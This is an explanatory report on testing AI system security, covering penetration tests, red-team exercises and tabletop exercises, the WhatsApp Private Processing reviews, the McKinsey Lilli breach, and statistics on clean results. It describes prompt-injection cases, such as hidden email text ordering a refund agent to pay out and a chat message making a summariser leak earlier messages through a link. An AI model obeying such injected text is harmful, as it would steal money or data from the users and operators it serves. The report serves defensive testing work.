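# Penetration tests, simulated attacks and tabletop exercises as checks on the security of AI systems

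## What are the security controls of an AI system, and how can they be tested?

A security control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. Examples include a locked server room, a rule about who may open a file, an alarm on unusual network traffic, and a written plan for responding to that alarm. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) depend on such controls to protect their models from theft and to stop outsiders from misusing the software around them. They also need evidence that the controls work in practice. Gathering that evidence is called validation, and organisations do it in three main ways. In an external penetration test, outside specialists try to break in. In a simulated attack, a team imitates a real attacker's whole campaign. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an incident talk through a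 hypothetical one.

Penetration tests, simulated attacks and tabletop exercises all come from conventional computer security, where the usual target was an office network. An AI system contains such a network, plus a model, which behaves unlike anything else on it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a model as the trained artefact, and a system as an application built around that model, with an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can be part of many systems with quite different risks. Here, "AI-enabled system" means the whole product or service, including the accounts, infrastructure and staff.

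### An example company

The example from here on is an invented company, Fernhill, that trained its own language model and sells access to it by subscription. Fernhill keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, on its own servers. It also runs a customer-service agent on the same model. An agent is a model that can act through software tools as well as write text. Fernhill's agent reads email sent to the support address, looks up the customer's account and can issue refunds.

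An attacker might want the money or the weights. Running a stolen model costs far less than training one, as RAND (2024), a US research organisation, pointed out. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief with a model's weights needs only its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief's copy also runs without the owner's safeguards or monitoring. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. A smaller model like Fernhill's would take less time to copy.

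Fernhill's controls fall into five layers.

| Layer | Example of a control at Fernhill |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and weights | Nobody can copy the weight files off their servers unless two administrators approve |
| Application and accounts | The agent's account in the payment system can refund at most $200 at a time, and only to the card that paid |
| Model behaviour | Fernhill trained the model to treat the text of an email as something to read, never as orders |
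| Monitoring | The security team gets an alert when several of the agent's refund requests fail in a row |
| People and procedures | A written plan names who may switch off the agent, and who stands in at weekends |

Most of these controls, except for the model-behaviour layer, would be familiar to a security team that had never worked with a language model. *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, borrows heavily from existing cybersecurity and includes two-person approval, narrow permissions and incident plans. It also explains that controls are layered so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system. For example, if a hostile email gets past the model's training, the $200 limit still caps each refund.

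### Prompt injection

That layer exists because of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Suppose somebody emails Fernhill about a late order and adds, in white type on a white background, that a supervisor has approved a full refund and the agent should issue it at once. Fernhill's software joins its own instructions and the email into a single prompt. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the trick can work because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far, and nothing inside it marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. Specialists call the attack indirect when, as here, the text reaches the model inside an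 email, a web page or a document.

Developers already have a fix for a similar-looking flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database always treat form input as data. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent, and advises developers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. The post's rule of thumb is that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. By that standard Fernhill's agent is badly designed, because it can issue refunds and a stranger may not. Fernhill has accepted the risk and put a limit on it.

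Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way.

### Why a model's behaviour is harder to test than an access rule

A tester can check the refund limit by logging in as the agent and asking the payment system for a $500 refund, which is over the limit. If the system refuses, it will refuse the same request tomorrow unless someone changes the settings, because it only compares two numbers. If the tester sends the agent a hostile email and the agent ignores it, that is much weaker evidence of how the agent will respond to later attacks. Models usually choose each token partly at random from several likely candidates, so the same email may get a different response on the next try, and an attacker can reword it in endless ways.

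*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports benchmark figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On one benchmark, attackers beat Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases when they had 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. At a success rate of 0.2%, a tester who made a hundred independent attempts would have about an 82% chance of seeing them all fail.

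The averages also hide where the weakness lies. If each attempt on Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly double the reported figure. The reported figure is probably lower because some of the benchmark's scenarios are easy to break and others very hard. Fernhill would want to know which kind its refund agent resembles, but it can't learn that from an average.

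The setting matters as much as the number of tries. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the same Claude model across 129 browser scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts Sol's failure rate at about 0.05% when attacks came directly through chat, and higher when they came through tools and outside content, which Fernhill's agent takes in all day.

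*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and a fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant's final reply also gave no hint of it. A tester at Fernhill who read the agent's replies but never opened the refund log could therefore miss a successful attack. The attackers saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the rates are closer to an upper bound for this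 kind of one-shot attack than to a forecast of real losses.

A count of successful attacks can overstate how many different attacks were found. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but still counted a reworded copy of an old attack as a new one. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks may be the same attack repeated, and reports that training agents on more of them left the agents easier to hijack. A count of failed attacks can also mislead. After 6,000 attempts to hack one AI assistant had all failed, Willison (2026) still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

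### Three questions about a control

People who ask whether a control works may be asking about its design, its coverage or its resistance to an opponent. Fernhill's refund limit could fail on any of these:

- **Is it well designed?** The limit applies to each refund and there is no limit per day, so a patient thief can collect $200 many times over.
- **Is it switched on everywhere it should be?** The payment system enforces the limit for the email agent, but an older chat tool still uses an account without one.
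- **Does it work against an opponent?** Somebody discovers that the agent can also issue store credit, which the limit does not cover, and talks it into doing so.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction. NIST wants assessors to determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". It also separates compliance monitoring, which verifies that the required measures are in place, from effectiveness monitoring, which tracks whether they keep working.

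Different evidence answers each question. A careful reader of Fernhill's refund policy could spot the missing daily limit in an afternoon, and a list of every account that can issue refunds would expose the old chat tool. Only somebody trying to get around the controls is likely to think of the store credit. In NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) consider hands-on testing less likely than document review to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration, because testers work with little time and a narrow scope. They recommend combining the two.

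### The three methods

An external penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt by outside specialists to find and exploit weaknesses within an agreed scope, which sets the systems, techniques and times the test may cover. Scarfone and colleagues note that most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one would. The client gets a list of findings, each describing a weakness with evidence, a severity rating and a suggested remedy. NIST lists penetration testing as control CA-8 in its catalogue and calls it especially important when an organisation moves from older to newer technology. NIST's example is a change of internet protocol, but handing a support desk to an agent surely qualifies too. Fernhill might give two consultants three weeks, an ordinary customer account and permission to attack the support agent and the weight servers.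 "External" here means that the testers come from outside the organisation. NIST uses the word for tests that start outside the network, but Fernhill's consultants could also start inside it.

A simulated attack imitates an attacker's whole campaign towards a goal, so it tests detection and response as well as prevention. NIST calls this a "red team exercise" in an extension of CA-8, and the methods may include phone calls and personal conversation as well as technical attacks. Often only senior management knows about the exercise, which Scarfone and colleagues call covert testing. They write that it is slow and costly, that it leaves many weaknesses undiscovered, and that the attackers normally take the most basic way in. But it gives a better picture of everyday security, because the staff are not on their guard. At Fernhill, the goal might be to get a harmless dummy file, stored beside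 the weights, out of the network over six weeks. Fernhill would then learn what the attacking team did, when, and whether anybody noticed. Threat-led penetration tests, a regulated form based on intelligence about likely attackers, are also simulated attacks despite their name.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents an invented incident and asks questions, and the people responsible discuss their roles and decisions without touching live systems. This definition comes from another NIST publication, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006). The guide distinguishes tabletop exercises from functional exercises, in which staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment, and reserves the word "test" for measurements on actual systems. Fernhill's facilitator might announce that it is ten on a Saturday night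 and the agent has issued 900 refunds since six, then ask who may switch it off and whether that person's phone number is in the plan.

### Scans, audits and bug bounties

Company documents often mention three related activities alongside these methods. The first is a vulnerability scan, an automated search that compares the software on a company's machines with a database of known flaws. A scanner reports that a flaw may exist, while a penetration tester exploits the flaw to confirm it. Scarfone and colleagues add that scanners raise many false alarms and can rate several flaws as minor even though they are serious in combination. Scans also miss attacks that deceive people, such as persuasive emails, because the database covers only software flaws.

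In a compliance audit, an auditor compares documents, settings and records with a standard such as ISO 27001. The auditor could confirm that Fernhill had approved its refund limit and configured it correctly even if nobody had tried to get round it. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers who report weaknesses. Within the rules, the researchers largely choose what to look at and when to stop, so a year without reports may only mean that nobody looked.

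### Two meanings of "red teaming"

NIST and the Frontier Model Forum use "red team" to mean a group that attacks an organisation's networks and systems and, in NIST's version, its staff. AI researchers mostly use the term for attempts to make a model misbehave through the text it reads. Hurel and colleagues use it that way, and Dziemian and colleagues call their contest a red teaming competition although contestants didn't have to break into a company's network. Either kind of test can completely miss the weaknesses that the other looks for. Fernhill could spend months attacking its agent with clever emails and still not know whether an intruder could copy the weights.

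From here on, "red team" means the people who carry out a simulated attack on an organisation, and "adversarial prompting" means attacks on a model through its input.

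## What happens in an external penetration test of an AI system?

An external penetration test follows much the same steps whether or not the target contains an AI model. The client and the testers first agree which attackers to worry about, what the testers may touch and how much they will know at the start. The testers then map the system, try to break into it, rate the weaknesses they find and write a report. The client fixes some of the weaknesses, and the testers return to check the fixes.

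An AI model adds work at every step of a penetration test. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. The guide covers the application, model, data and infrastructure layers. Srivastava explains in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that a conventional web application test may not show, for example, whether a document search leaks confidential data or whether somebody can trick an agent into unauthorised actions. OWASP also maintains the AI Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of requirements that a tester can check, covering a model's life from data collection to retirement.

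### Two reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Clients usually keep test reports private, so outsiders seldom see a full one for an AI product. But in early 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, hired two security firms to examine the same new AI service, and both reports are public. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Trail of Bits, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes that of NCC Group.

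WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta can't read them. But a user who wants an AI summary of unread messages has to send them in readable form to a model on Meta's servers. Private Processing is meant to allow this while keeping the messages from Meta. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the server's owner should be unable to look inside. Before sending any messages, the WhatsApp app requests an attestation, a processor-signed report containing a fingerprint of the software inside the environment. The app closes the connection unless Cloudflare, an outside company, has provided a signature for that fingerprint. Another outside company, Fastly, forwards the requests without the user's internet address.

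| | Hess and colleagues, Trail of Bits | Bakos Lang and colleagues, NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025, plus 5 engineer-days to check repairs | 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 |
| Access | Source code, documents and deployed machines | Source code, documents and development versions of the service |
| Findings | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
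| After repairs | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
| Main exclusions | Physical attacks, partners' software, chip firmware, a full analysis of the software that runs the model | Partners' services, outside software components, supply-chain attacks in depth |

The total of 49 findings in heise online's *Writing Help* counts several weaknesses twice, because both teams found them.

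The two reviews are a fair guide to the steps because, in both, outside specialists looked for exploitable weaknesses within an agreed scope and a fixed time. The Trail of Bits team also ran attacks on Meta's machines. The reviews differ from the popular picture of a break-in, since both firms call their work an assessment or a review and the NCC Group team mostly read source code.

### Threat model

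A threat model lists the attackers, assets and routes of attack that a defence should cover. Unusually, the main attacker in Hess and colleagues' model is their client, Meta. They assumed that its engineers might use their administrator rights and physical access to the servers against users. They spent two engineer-weeks reading Meta's design documents and questioning its specialists. From this they listed the system's components, the people who could threaten each one (including staff at Fastly, Cloudflare and the chip makers) and the scenarios to test.

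With a language model, the list of attackers also has to include anyone whose text the model will read. For Fernhill's refund agent, that is everyone with an email address, and for a WhatsApp summary, it is every member of the chat.

The two teams treated this differently. Hess and colleagues excluded one kind of prompt injection, in which a user tries to bypass the model's guardrails or extract its system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text). None of their scenarios had one chat member using the model to steal another's messages.

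Bakos Lang and colleagues considered an attack by someone who joins a WhatsApp group late. The newcomer can't see the earlier messages, but the model reads old and new messages together when another member asks for a summary. The newcomer could post a message that makes the model put a link in the summary, with parts of the earlier conversation hidden in the link's address. Any member who tapped the link would send those parts to the newcomer's server. Trail of Bits had capable people looking at the same service in the same months, and their threat model is probably why they didn't report this attack.

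### Scope and rules of engagement

The scope nearly always leaves out something the product's security depends on. In Private Processing, users stay anonymous only as long as Fastly and Meta don't pool what they know. A contract forbids this, but Hess and colleagues examined neither the contract nor Fastly's software. They had good reason, since Meta can't authorize attacks on another company's servers. Many companies that build on AI have the same problem with the model, because they rent it from a developer. Fernhill trained its own model, so it can let the consultants attack all of it.

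The rules of engagement set the hours the testers may work, whom they call if something breaks, and what they do with any customer data they come across. Testing an agent that can take actions requires a few extra rules. Fernhill's consultants would be asking the agent for refunds, so they need invented customers and a payment account that moves no real money. They also have to remove anything they plant, because the agent will keep reading a hostile document left among the files it searches.

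### Level of access

Testers can start with only a web address, with an ordinary user account, or with the source code. Testing with no inside knowledge is called black-box testing, and testing with full knowledge is called white-box testing. For AI systems, some options in between are also useful. The client might show the testers the system prompt, give them a log of every tool the agent used, or let them query the model with its filters turned off.

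Meta gave both teams its source code. This suits a threat model in which the attacker is a Meta engineer, who would already have the code. It also saves time, because some of the flaws lay deep in start-up scripts on machines that no customer can reach, and testers without the code might have needed months just to learn that the scripts existed.

Fernhill's case is less obvious, because its likely attacker is a customer who can't see the code. Testing from an ordinary account would be more realistic. But real attackers can take as long as they like, and the two consultants have only three weeks. Together, that is half the effort that Trail of Bits spent on its main review. Giving them the code as well would partly make up for the limited time.

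### Reconnaissance

In reconnaissance, the testers work out what the system consists of and how its parts connect. They can find problems at this stage even with full documentation, because software and its documentation can come to differ over time. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's software used version 1.2 of TLS, the standard encryption protocol for internet connections, although the design documents specified version 1.3. Bakos Lang and colleagues noticed that Meta's diagrams left out connections from the protected machines to NVIDIA servers that verify that the graphics processors are genuine. Both findings were minor, although an omission like the second can keep a security team from monitoring a connection.

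For an AI system, the map should also show all of the model's inputs. Respan, a software company, lists the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents, tool outputs and the conversation so far. An attacker might get text in through any of them. Retrieved documents can also leak. If Fernhill's agent searches past support cases for similar problems, one customer's case could turn up in a reply to another customer.

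The testers then list the tools the agent can use, the account each tool uses and what that account may do. At Fernhill this list would include the store credit, which the refund limit doesn't cover, and the testers could find this gap without sending the agent any messages.

The last addition is the model's supply chain, meaning where the weights came from and how they reach the server. The WhatsApp summariser used Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose weights Meta has released publicly, and a private Meta model checked the summaries. Hess and colleagues found that the servers loaded the weights from pickle files, a common machine-learning format that can contain code as well as numbers. The code runs when a server opens the file. A malicious employee could have hidden code there to copy users' messages, and reviewers find such code harder to spot in a weight file than in source code. Meta fixed this,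 and Bakos Lang and colleagues recorded that it now uses a safer format.

### Exploitation

Next the testers try to show that a suspected weakness has real consequences. When a computer starts, it reads tables that describe its hardware. Hess and colleagues noticed that the attestation fingerprint didn't cover these tables, although the untrusted part of the server supplied them. They wrote a table for a nonexistent device, started a protected machine with it, and confirmed that the fake device had written a harmless marker into the machine's memory. A real attacker could have used the same method to read users' messages, and the fingerprint would still have looked correct. Meta fixed the weakness with a new start-up program that verifies the tables.

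Hess and colleagues supported many of their findings with argument alone. They often wrote a short exploit scenario, a story of how an attacker might use the weakness, without carrying it out. In other cases they only raised a possibility, for instance that a server's operator might be able to infer a user's words from the way the processor uses its short-term memory. They didn't test this and recommended more research. Readers of a test report should check what kind of evidence supports each finding.

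How serious a weakness looks also depends on how far the testers pursue it. Both teams noticed that the protected machines read a settings file at start-up and that the fingerprint didn't cover it. Bakos Lang and colleagues observed that somebody could change the network addresses in the file unnoticed, and rated the finding low. Hess and colleagues worked out that the file could make the machine load a malicious program with full privileges, and rated it high. Meta's repair, which accepts only a fixed list of settings and a narrow set of characters, fixes both problems.

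Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) argues that negative testing, which checks what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input, could have caught many of the issues the audit found. Meta's developers could have run such tests themselves before the audit.

Attacks on the model's behaviour need repeated trials, because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose Fernhill's consultants send one hostile email 200 times and the agent issues a refund six times. The success rate is 3% for that wording, model version and settings. The consultants should record the rate and these conditions, along with the refund log, or nobody will be able to repeat the test.

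Testers can also assume that an attacker has already fooled the model, log in as the agent and see what its account can do. Bakos Lang and colleagues reasoned similarly. They regard prompt injection as a property of all language models and guardrails as useful but not a firm barrier, so their main concern is how much a manipulated model could reach.

The WhatsApp summariser had no tools, and the team concluded that prompt injection could at worst give a user an incorrect summary. Their finding about links shows that this slightly understated the risk, because an incorrect summary can do real damage if the app turns part of it into a link the user can tap.

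### Severity ratings

The client uses severity ratings to decide what to repair first. The two teams found several of the same weaknesses, so their ratings can be compared.

| Weakness | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The fingerprint did not cover the file of start-up settings | High | Low |
| The app believed the processor's own report of its firmware version | High | Low |
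| The app accepted any genuine AMD processor, including one outside Meta's control | High | Low |
| Meta handed out the keys for anonymous requests and could have given one user a special key | Medium | Medium |
| Signed approvals for old software never expired | Informational | Medium |
| The length of an encrypted reply could reveal a little about its content | Low | Informational |

Much of the disagreement comes from the scales. Hess and colleagues rate severity, which is how bad the result would be, separately from difficulty, and they rated the firmware weakness high on both. Bakos Lang and colleagues combine impact, ease of exploitation and other factors into one overall risk rating. They gave the same weakness high impact but low exploitability, and its overall rating was low.

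The scales don't fully explain the ratings, though. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated six findings high for impact and low for exploitability. They gave five of these an overall rating of low and one, the missing expiry date, a rating of medium, so they must also have used judgement. One report has eight high ratings and the other has none, but a client would learn very little about WhatsApp from that difference.

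Many companies rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, based on questions such as whether the attacker needs an account and what data the flaw exposes. Meta, for instance, requires its staff to deal with any known flaw in the service's application software that scores 4 or more.

CVSS works reasonably well for most of the weaknesses in the table, but badly for a model's behaviour. It can record that an attack may need several tries but not how often it succeeds, so an email that works 3% of the time could get the same score as one that works 60% of the time. It also scores a flaw in a product, while the harm from prompt injection depends mostly on what the customer has connected to the model. At a 3% success rate, a thousand hostile emails to Fernhill's agent would produce about 30 refunds, or $6,000 at the $200 limit. If Fernhill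 raised the limit to $2,000, the loss would be ten times as large with no change to the model.

OWASP is working on a scoring system for AI that extends CVSS. AI Era's *OWASP* dates version 0.8 to March 2026, and the version number suggests that the system isn't finished. Until a better system exists, a tester can report the success rate, the number of trials and the permissions of the agent's account alongside whatever rating the client's system requires.

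Bakos Lang and colleagues made this kind of judgement about the link in the summary. They rated its impact high but its exploitability and overall risk low, reasoning that the other members would see the hostile message in the chat. That seems right for a family group, but the rating looks too low for a group of several hundred strangers, where people ask for a summary because they haven't read the messages.

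### Report, repair and retest

The final report describes the scope and its limits, then the findings. Hess and colleagues explain each weakness, often add an exploit scenario, and separate what the client should do soon from what can wait. Where Meta left a weakness unfixed, they usually include its reasons. The team delivered a draft on 4 March 2025, checked fixes in April and May, and delivered the final version in August.

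A repair can change the model or the system around it. Qualysec, a security-testing company, mentions retraining the model as one remedy that testers may recommend. Meta fixed the link in the summary more simply, by stopping the app from turning any part of a summary into a clickable link. The model is as easy to fool as before, but an attacker gains much less by fooling it. The National Cyber Security Centre's post recommended this approach for prompt injection in general. It also makes the retest easy, because Bakos Lang and colleagues only had to confirm that links no longer worked, and the result of that check doesn't depend on chance.

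A repair to the model itself is harder to check. Suppose Fernhill retrains its model and the consultants send the same email another 20 times without getting a refund. If the success rate were still 3%, 20 failures in a row would happen about 54% of the time. 200 failures in a row would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so they would be reasonable evidence that the repair has worked against that wording. The consultants would still have to try new wordings, because a paraphrase can succeed even after the original email stops working.

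Clients don't fix every problem the testers find. Trail of Bits says Meta chose not to fix eight findings, all of low or informational severity. Meta decided, for example, that the length of encrypted replies revealed too little to justify the work. It partly fixed another finding, about two outdated encryption libraries. It updated one but kept a version of the other, OpenSSL, with a known low-severity flaw, because the latest version slowed the service down and Meta saw no practical way to exploit the flaw.

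Status labels vary between firms as much as the ratings do. Meta began publishing the identities of its own machines in an outside log to deal with the problem of foreign processors. Hess and colleagues call the weakness partially resolved. Bakos Lang and colleagues retested in April, when the change was still a plan, and list the weakness as not fixed, with a note from Meta that the log now exists.

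A retest also covers only the version that the testers saw. Meta published new editions of *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the technical guide to the service, in March and October 2026, and heise online describes a writing assistant that runs on the same system. Bakos Lang and colleagues had warned in particular about extending the summariser to read pictures as well as text, because an attacker could then hide instructions in a meme and wait for an innocent member to forward it to a group.

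### The Lilli case

Most of the WhatsApp findings concern subtle faults in a complex design, but a much more ordinary weakness exposed an AI system at the consulting firm McKinsey in early 2026. The system, Lilli, is an internal assistant that staff use to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's files. On 9 March CodeWall, a security start-up, announced that it had broken into Lilli within two hours, using an AI agent and no login. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reported that the hackers had gained access to millions of internal messages and could identify sensitive files. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) lists 57,000 user accounts, 728,000 files, more than 46.5 million chat messages and 3.68 million passages of text that Lilli could retrieve.

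None of the weaknesses that let CodeWall in was specific to AI. According to Traefik Labs' *The McKinsey Breach Was SQL Injection* (2026), Lilli had more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where software accepts requests, and 22 of them didn't require a login. The agent then got into the database by SQL injection. McKinsey's developers had used parameterised queries, the standard defence, for the values users typed in, but left another part of the queries unprotected.

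McKinsey replied on 11 March in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), confirming the vulnerability and saying that it had fixed it within hours. The firm said its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. NHIMG, a security training group, reviewed CodeWall's evidence and found that the evidence about files consists of names and download addresses, so CodeWall could have seen that a sensitive file existed without opening it. The accounts are harder to reconcile on the messages, since consultants presumably discuss clients with their assistant. But having access to 46.5 million messages doesn't mean CodeWall read them, and McKinsey's denial covers only client information.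 Outsiders can be fairly sure that the vulnerability existed, but much less sure what data anyone took.

CodeWall's work was more like a bug bounty than an external penetration test in the sense used here. CodeWall chose the target itself, under a McKinsey programme that invited outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and nobody had agreed a threat model with it or given it the source code. Still, an unprotected endpoint and an SQL injection are standard things for a penetration tester to look for in any web application.

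### Which layers the tests reached

Lilli's most worrying weakness was that an intruder could have used the flaw to rewrite the assistant's instructions for tens of thousands of consultants without touching the model or installing any new software. This was possible because McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database as the messages, and the flaw let an intruder change the database as well as read it. NHIMG points out that CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any prompts.

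A team that spent a month typing hostile prompts into Lilli's chat window would probably have missed this flaw. A web tester with no interest in AI could have found it in a day or two, but might have reported it only as a leak of messages. To see the whole problem, a tester has to check the database and know what a system prompt does. OWASP's guide covers the application and the model together, which should make testers less likely to miss part of a problem like this.

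Private Processing protects its system prompts differently. Meta logs a fingerprint of each prompt with Cloudflare, and the service checks it along with the fingerprints of the software and the model. If somebody secretly changed a prompt, the check would fail. Bakos Lang and colleagues could therefore read the prompts, judge them fit for their purpose and have some confidence that users would get the same ones, whereas a reviewer who read Lilli's prompts in February 2026 could not have had that confidence.

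The two WhatsApp reviews covered the infrastructure, the application and, to a lesser extent, the model's behaviour. They barely covered monitoring or the people who would respond to an attack. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to write a detailed incident response plan for every component, and they knew of no internal tool that would detect if the service's access tokens were logged by mistake. But Meta's staff didn't have to detect an intruder, because they knew about the reviews and were helping with them. McKinsey, in contrast, had not scheduled anything with CodeWall. It says that a security researcher alerted it to the vulnerability, but doesn't mention whether any of its own alarms went off.

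## What does a clean penetration test prove?

A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists. When the Trail of Bits team wrote a marker into the memory of one of Meta's protected machines, they showed that the fingerprint did not cover everything it should. A failed break-in is much weaker evidence that a system is secure, because the report looks the same whether the system has no serious flaw or the testers missed one. A clean report only lowers the odds of a flaw, by an amount that depends on how often the testers find such flaws when they exist.

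### The odds after a clean report

Suppose Fernhill's head of security thinks, before any test, that there is a 30% chance of a serious flaw in the refund system. Suppose also that consultants like Fernhill's find such a flaw 60% of the time when there is one.

Of 1,000 companies in the same position, 300 would have a serious flaw. The consultants would find it at 180 of them and miss it at 120. The 700 companies without the flaw would also get clean reports, making 820 clean reports in total. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a company has a serious flaw from 30% to 120 in 820, or about 14.6%.

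This is an application of Bayes' theorem. If p is the chance of a flaw before the test and d is the detection rate, the chance after a clean report is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]. Both inputs matter a lot:

| Chance of a flaw before the test | After a clean test that detects 20% | Detects 60% | Detects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 14.6% | 4.1% |
| 60% | 54.5% | 37.5% | 13.0% |

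After a clean test with 60% detection, a company that starts at 60% is still worse off than Fernhill was before it hired anyone. The detection rate is zero for a flaw outside the scope. If Fernhill left the old chat tool out of the scope, a clean report provides no evidence about that tool's unlimited account.

Hiring a second firm helps if it works differently. If its chance of missing the flaw is independent of the first firm's, a second clean report lowers the 14.6% figure to about 6.4%. If it uses the same tools in the same way, it will probably miss whatever the first firm missed, and the figure will barely change.

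### Estimating what the testers missed

The 60% was an assumption, and few clients know the real figure. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), a paper on predicting software flaws, mentions two ways to measure it. A company can plant flaws and count how many the testers find. Or it can leave the first team's findings unfixed and see how many of them a second team finds.

Ecologists use the second method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and check what share of the next catch has marks. Suppose one tester finds 12 weaknesses at Fernhill, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second tester found 4 of the first tester's 12, or a third. If the second tester also found a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total (12 × 10 / 4). Together the testers found 18 of them, or about 60%, and both would have missed the other 12 or so.

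The estimate is rough because there are so few findings. With 5 findings in common instead of 4, it would be 24, and with 3 it would be 40. The Chapman formula, a version for small samples, gives (12 + 1)(10 + 1)/(4 + 1) − 1, or about 28. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies this formula to cross-references in a computer-checked proof and discusses what can bias the estimate.

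The method assumes that:

- **Both testers face the same weaknesses.** Fernhill can't repair or add anything between the two tests, and the scope has to be the same.
- **One tester's finds don't affect the other's chances.** If both run the same scanner, they will share too many findings and the estimate will be too low. If one specialises in networks and the other in prompts, they will share too few and it will be too high.
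- **All weaknesses are equally easy to find.** In practice both testers find the easy ones. This makes the overlap too large and hides the hard ones, which may be the ones a skilled attacker would use.
- **Somebody can tell when two findings are the same.** Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread one and record an animal that doesn't exist. Nobody ever catches it again, so they overestimate the population. Two testers who describe one flaw in different words cause the same error.

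The two WhatsApp reviews show how far off such an estimate can be. They have 28 and 21 findings, and share at least the six listed in the table of severity ratings. An overlap of six would imply 98 weaknesses in total, of which the teams found 43. But the teams had different threat models, Meta was making repairs in the meantime, and each firm divided problems into findings in its own way. These differences probably reduced the overlap and inflated the estimate, so the reviews don't show that another 55 flaws remain.

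Researchers disagree about whether such statistics work for automated testing. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the fish method for fuzzing because it's often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and because the catches aren't independent. It concludes that a fuzzing run without crashes gives little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities that remain.

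*STADS* (2018) is more optimistic and borrows a different method from ecology, the Good-Turing estimator, which uses the number of species seen exactly once. Suppose Fernhill's agent receives 200 generated emails, and six kinds of reaction occur only once. The chance that the next email produces a new kind of reaction is then about 6/200, or 3%. *STADS* treats this figure as an upper bound on the risk that remains after a clean run. The bound covers only errors that the email generator could trigger, and a human attacker would choose emails differently. The figure is still useful for deciding when to stop testing, because it's too early to stop while the agent keeps reacting in new ways.

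### Counting failed attacks on a model

The consultants can quantify what a clean result shows about the model's behaviour without guessing a detection rate. If every hostile email has the same chance p of working, independently of the others, then n emails all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

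After 200 failed emails, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.5%. If the true rate were higher, 200 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

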